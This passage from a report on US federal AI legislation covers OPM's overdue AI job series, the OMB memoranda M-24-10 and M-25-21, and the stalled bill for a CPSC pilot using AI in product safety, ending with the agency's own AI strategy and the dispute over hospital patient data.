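OPM cited competing priorities for not creating the job series, but its officials also told GAO that a single series would not suit agencies' needs because AI work cuts across many existing occupations. OPM instead planned to publish a guide to help agencies recognise AI work, classify the posts and judge applicants. It said this guide would satisfy the Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue*.

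The argument has some merit. A statistician who builds fraud models at the Treasury and a computer scientist who tests medical software at Veterans Affairs might both spend most of their time on AI, but they trained for different professions. Moving both into one AI series could make it harder to set sensible requirements for either job.

But Congress had also let OPM update an existing series to include AI positions. OPM's objection to a single new series does not explain why it could not do that, and a guide is neither a new series nor an updated one. Following up on the recommendations in May 2024, GAO accepted that OPM had completed the headcount and forecasts but kept the recommendation open because OPM had still not created or updated a series.

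A series also makes AI workers easier to find and count. If the statistician and the computer scientist keep their old job codes, a search of personnel records by code will not show that either works on AI. OPM produced an estimate without a series, so a series would mainly have made later counts easier to repeat.

At a House hearing in January 2024, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, complained that Congress was still waiting for the job series and for an account of the government's AI talent gaps, MeriTalk reported. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, praised OPM for letting agencies hire AI staff directly, without the usual competitive process, but warned that without a forecast and a job series, President Biden's "talent surge" could become a "talent blip". OPM told Nextgov/FCW in February that it had finished the forecasts, though GAO had not yet seen evidence of this when it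 wrote its December report.

### The memoranda of 2024 and 2025

OMB published its draft memorandum in November 2023, within weeks of Biden signing Executive Order 14110 on AI. GAO describes the draft as a response to that order. The order very probably explains the timing, since OMB had by then missed the Act's deadline by more than two years.

The Act still gave the memorandum a legal basis of its own. When OMB issued the final version, M-24-10, in March 2024, it also published a response to public comments. In that response, OMB (2024) cited section 104(a) of the Act, which requires the memorandum, as one of its legal authorities. Some commenters had asked for further consequences for agencies that did not comply. GAO judged that M-24-10 met most of the Act's requirements but did not include the required template for agency plans, so agencies had to start writing their plans without it.

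President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and told OMB to revise the memorandum. The replacement, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, came out on 3 April 2025. In a footnote, OMB director Russell Vought (2025) wrote that the Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". Biden's order, by then revoked, no longer required one. Trump had asked for a new memorandum anyway, so the Act did not save the policy by itself, but it kept OMB from simply withdrawing the old memorandum and leaving agencies with nothing.

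Trump's 2020 order on AI in government had left out independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. M-25-21 covers them because, according to Vought, the Act's definition of an agency includes them.

M-25-21 emphasizes rapid AI adoption more, but it keeps many of the safeguards. Agencies must have a chief AI officer and apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect the public. If an agency cannot adequately reduce a system's risks, it must stop using it. The fraud-checking software described earlier would very likely fall under these rules. Vought also wrote that the memorandum should protect privacy, so agency plans must now address privacy, as McNerney had said they would.

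Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new list of high-impact uses omits some earlier entries, including certain uses in election infrastructure. It adds that agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact systems into compliance or shut them down, compared with December 2024 under M-24-10.

M-25-21 gave agencies 180 days to respond, until 30 September 2025. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) is dated that day.

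### What still applied in late 2026

The section creating GSA's AI centre had a five-year limit and expired on 27 December 2025. Congress does not appear to have renewed it. An unofficial copy of the U.S. Code's *AI Center of Excellence* from June 2026 still has the original five-year limit, with no extension. The Act therefore no longer requires GSA to run the centre.

The expiry has probably made little practical difference. GSA had run the centre without this law in 2019 and 2020, and it was still promoting its AI work in *AI in Action* (2025) four days after the deadline. Another law, passed three weeks before McNerney's, set up a wider GSA programme to help agencies modernise their technology. That programme may include AI and lasts until December 2027. GSA can therefore keep advising agencies, but it can also stop offering help with AI.

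The sunset does not affect the other duties. OPM has delivered the timetable, skills list, headcount and forecasts, but apparently has not yet created or updated the job series. In September 2025 GAO reported that agencies had carried out four of its 35 recommendations by July of that year. GAO had already closed four by the summer of 2024, and those did not include the ones on the job series or OMB's template. The Act sets no end date for the job series duty, so it continues until OPM creates or updates a series or Congress changes the law.

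OMB's duty to update its guidance lasts longest. Counting from M-25-21, GAO expects the next update by 3 April 2027 and further updates every two years until April 2037. Agencies have 180 days after each update to publish a plan or declare that they do not use AI. If OMB waits until the April deadline, the next plans will be due on 30 September 2027.

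## The bill to use AI in product safety, 2020 to 2026

McNerney's other bill on the government's own use of AI covered only the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees more than 15,000 consumer products and finds and recalls dangerous ones. In 2020, McNerney and Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI for Consumer Product Safety Act (H.R. 8128), which would have required the agency to try out AI in its work. McNerney said it would build on the AI in Government Act, according to Escalon Times' *AI Legislation Promotes Consumer Product Safety*. The House has passed versions of the bill four times, but the Senate has never passed one.

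### What the bill would require

The 2020 text, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), gave the CPSC a year to start a pilot programme. The pilot had to use AI for at least one of four purposes:

- tracking trends in injuries involving consumer products;
- identifying hazards in consumer products;
- monitoring shops and websites for recalled products on sale, whether new or used;
- identifying imports that the government must keep out of the country under section 17(a) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, such as products that break a federal safety rule.

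The CPSC would have had to consult AI and cybersecurity experts, retailers, manufacturers and consumer safety organisations. Within 180 days of the pilot's end, it would have had to publish a report on whether and how far AI had improved its work, and send it to the House and Senate commerce committees.

These requirements were light. The CPSC could have chosen just one of the four tasks, and the bill provided no money. The bill also set no length for the pilot. Because the 180-day deadline for the report began only when the pilot ended, the agency could have delayed the report by extending the pilot.

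In September 2020 the Energy and Commerce Committee added two measures to the bill on blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, and approved the package by voice vote. The Blockchain Innovation Act called for a Commerce Department study of blockchain, including whether it could help prevent fraud. The Digital Taxonomy Act called for an FTC report on the agency's work against fraud involving digital tokens, such as cryptocurrencies. The combined bill became the Consumer Safety Technology Act. Darren Soto, the Florida Democrat behind the AI JOBS Act, had co-written both additions, which probably helps explain why he later took over the bill.

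### From injury reports to a recall

Suppose the plug on one model of space heater overheats and burns people. In one month the CPSC receives 10,050 injury reports from hospitals, 50 of them about this plug. Software scans the doctors' notes and flags every report that appears to describe a burn from a heater's plug.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about the faulty plug | 40 | 10 | 50 |
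| Other reports | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Total | 140 | 9,910 | 10,050 |

The software flags 80 percent of the real cases and only 1 percent of the other reports. But 100 of the 140 reports it flags are false alarms, because other injuries are much more common.

CPSC staff then read 140 reports instead of 10,050. They discard the false alarms and notice that the other 40 involve the same heater model. Investigators test the heater and ask the manufacturer about sales and complaints. Officials then decide whether to seek a recall, issue a warning or do nothing.

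The agency could miss the hazard before the software runs, because some people treat a burn at home and some doctors write "burn to hand" without mentioning a heater. The way the agency collects its data can also cause a false alarm. If twice as many hospitals start sending reports, the number of reported heater burns will roughly double even though the heater is no more dangerous.

Staff can make the software stricter to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more real cases. A stricter setting might cut false alarms from 100 to 20, but also cut the number of real cases found from 40 to 25. For the heater, 25 similar burns would probably still reveal the pattern. For an infant sleeper with three reported deaths, missing one or two reports could hide it.

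False alarms are also much easier to count than missed cases, because staff find them when they read the flagged reports. To find missed cases, staff would have to read reports the software did not flag, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about one of the ten. The bill called for "findings and data" from the pilot but did not specifically require error rates, so the CPSC could have reported the time saved without measuring how many cases the software missed.

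### McNerney's case and the four House votes

McNerney argued on the House floor that AI could help the CPSC find hazards such as exploding laptops, faulty USB chargers, furniture that tips over and unsafe infant sleep products, and that finding them sooner would speed up recalls and save lives. He said CPSC commissioners had told the committee that AI could help them. In 2021 he argued that the pilot would serve as an example for other agencies (Congressional Record, 2021). He gave no evidence that AI would outperform the CPSC's existing methods, but the pilot was meant to test whether it would.

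Frank Pallone, the committee's chairman, focused instead on recalled products still being sold online. Consumer Reports had found the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play and other inclined sleepers, which were linked to dozens of infant deaths, for sale on Facebook Marketplace and Craigslist months after their recall. The CPSC already knew about the hazard, so faster detection would not have helped, but software that searched online listings for recalled goods might have.

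| House action | Bill | Sponsors | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2020 | H.R. 8128 | McNerney and Burgess | Voice vote |
| June 2021 | H.R. 3723 | McNerney and Burgess | Recorded vote |
| 14 May 2024 | H.R. 4814 | Soto, with Burgess and others | Voice vote |
| 14 July 2025 | H.R. 1770 | Soto, with Kathy Castor, Lori Trahan and Erin Houchin | 336 to 36 |

All four versions passed under suspension of the rules, and nobody spoke against the bill in any debate. Matt Rosendale, a Montana Republican, demanded the recorded vote in 2021, but he had just done the same for the previous bill, so he may have had no particular objection to this one. In 2025, 32 Republicans and 4 Democrats voted no, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 14, 2025* (2025).

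The main reservation came from Pallone, a supporter, who said in 2024 that the bill was "no replacement for properly funding these agencies" (Congressional Record, 2024). A year later, he asked Republicans to oppose what he called President Trump's attempts to weaken or dismantle the agencies (GovInfo).

The AI part of the bill hardly changed in five years. McNerney's 2021 version repeated the 2020 text. Soto's 2024 version kept the four purposes but gave the CPSC a year instead of 180 days to report after the pilot. It also required the consultations to follow section 6 of the Consumer Product Safety Act, which restricts what the agency can disclose about companies and their products. The blockchain study became narrower, and the FTC had to report once instead of every year. The 2025 version kept the 2024 AI text.

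By 2025 the bill was routine enough for a mistake to get through in its official report. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* (2025) gives the bill's goal as a mandatory safety standard for retractable awnings. Someone had evidently copied the sentence from a report on another bill.

### Why the Senate has not acted

Nobody involved appears to have explained publicly why the bill keeps stalling. In 2021, Burgess told the House only that the first version had failed to advance in the Senate. Bracken reported in *Consumer product regulators would get AI assist from House bill* that the 2024 version had also stalled there, but gave no reason.

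The Senate may have run out of time in 2020, when the House passed the bill about three months before the end of the Congress. But the Senate had about 18 months to consider the 2021 version, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The most likely reason is low priority. The Senate takes up relatively few bills on their own, and this one was small and had no urgent deadline. Even the AI in Government Act, which had Senate sponsors from the start, became law only as part of a larger bill.

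In September 2025, Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, introduced S. 2766, a Senate bill matching the House product safety bill. Both sat on the Commerce Committee, which was responsible for S. 2766. Curtis argued that AI could catch dangerous products "before they hurt families", according to his office. Congress Docket's *Consumer Safety Technology Act* showed no further action on S. 2766 by June 2026, and PolicySoup's *AI for Consumer Product Safety Act* showed the House bill still in committee late that month.

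In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved bills on chatbots, young people's privacy and AI toys, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, but the product safety bill, H.R. 1770, was not among them. H.R. 1770 apparently remains in committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

### Mary Boyle's reservations

When the House committee approved the bill in March 2025, Mary Boyle, a Democratic member of the CPSC, said she was "very encouraged" by it but raised two concerns that it did not address (Boyle, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act*).

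The first was the safety of products that contain AI, especially toys that imitate human companionship and might manipulate children. Boyle wanted the CPSC to become better able to study such products and to help set standards for them. The bill covers the agency's own use of AI, so a pilot could succeed without anyone testing an AI toy. But one of the bills that the Senate committee approved in August 2026 would help provide independent evidence about toys with AI chatbots, according to Office of Sen. Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026).

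The second was money, as Boyle said the agency's resources had become "increasingly constrained", though she expressed confidence in the staff. This matters for the pilot because, although software can reduce the number of reports staff must read, people still have to check the flagged ones, test products and deal with manufacturers. Trump dismissed Boyle and the other two Democratic commissioners on 9 May 2025, leaving two Republicans, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*. After more than a year of cuts, former staff feared the agency was weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

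### The CPSC adopts AI without the bill

The CPSC has gone ahead with AI anyway. At a public meeting in August 2025, its leaders said they would use AI to look for injury trends in social media posts and online reviews. Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Signals Shift to AI-Driven Product Safety Oversight* (2025) warned that bots and misinformation could cause false alarms, a risk the agency acknowledged. The agency's operating plan for the 2026 fiscal year then included a pilot very close to the first task on McNerney's list. The pilot would use AI to classify health records and incident reports, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan*.

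The CPSC's AI strategy, which its executive director signed on 25 August 2026, describes tools that staff already use, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant and machine learning models that classify products and fill in missing data. The agency also plans to use AI to analyse injury data, pick out risky imports and help officers judge whether a sample product is illegal or hazardous. The examples cover three of the bill's four purposes but not the fourth, searching for recalled goods on sale, which Pallone had emphasised.

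The strategy follows M-25-21, the White House memorandum that the AI in Government Act required. McNerney's earlier law has therefore played a small part in how the CPSC manages AI, although the bill he wrote for the agency has never taken effect.

The CPSC plans to publish its strategy and a list of its AI uses, and to monitor how its systems perform. Soto's bill would also require it to consult outsiders and report publicly to Congress on how far AI had improved its work.

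The main dispute about the agency's AI plans concerns patient data, and neither the bill nor the strategy has settled it. For decades hospitals have voluntarily reported product injuries to the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System without patients' names, birthdates or addresses. The CPSC is now rebuilding the system to take in electronic records. *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reported in July that the agency was pressing hospitals for records that included injuries unrelated to consumer products. A letter published by the Office of Sen. Markey (2026) objected that the agency wanted identifiable records of every emergency visit, including those for vaccine reactions and contact with stingrays.

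The hospitals' trade association, AHA (2026), also saw possible benefits, writing that automated reporting, if done appropriately, could reduce entry errors, speed up recall alerts and give the CPSC a larger sample. Robles (2026) reported in *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* that by late August the agency was telling hospitals that participation was voluntary, despite earlier letters to the contrary.

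Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat, had called McNerney's pilot "exactly the right approach" in 2020. On 9 November 2026, she and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had introduced the MY DATA Act in the Senate, led a letter objecting to the wider data collection and the security risks of using AI on patient records, according to her office's *Schakowsky and Blumenthal Lead Call for Trump Administration to Halt Program* (2026). McNerney's pilot would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because the bill's AI provisions have never mentioned privacy. They require the CPSC to consult cybersecurity experts but set no limits on the personal data it can collect.
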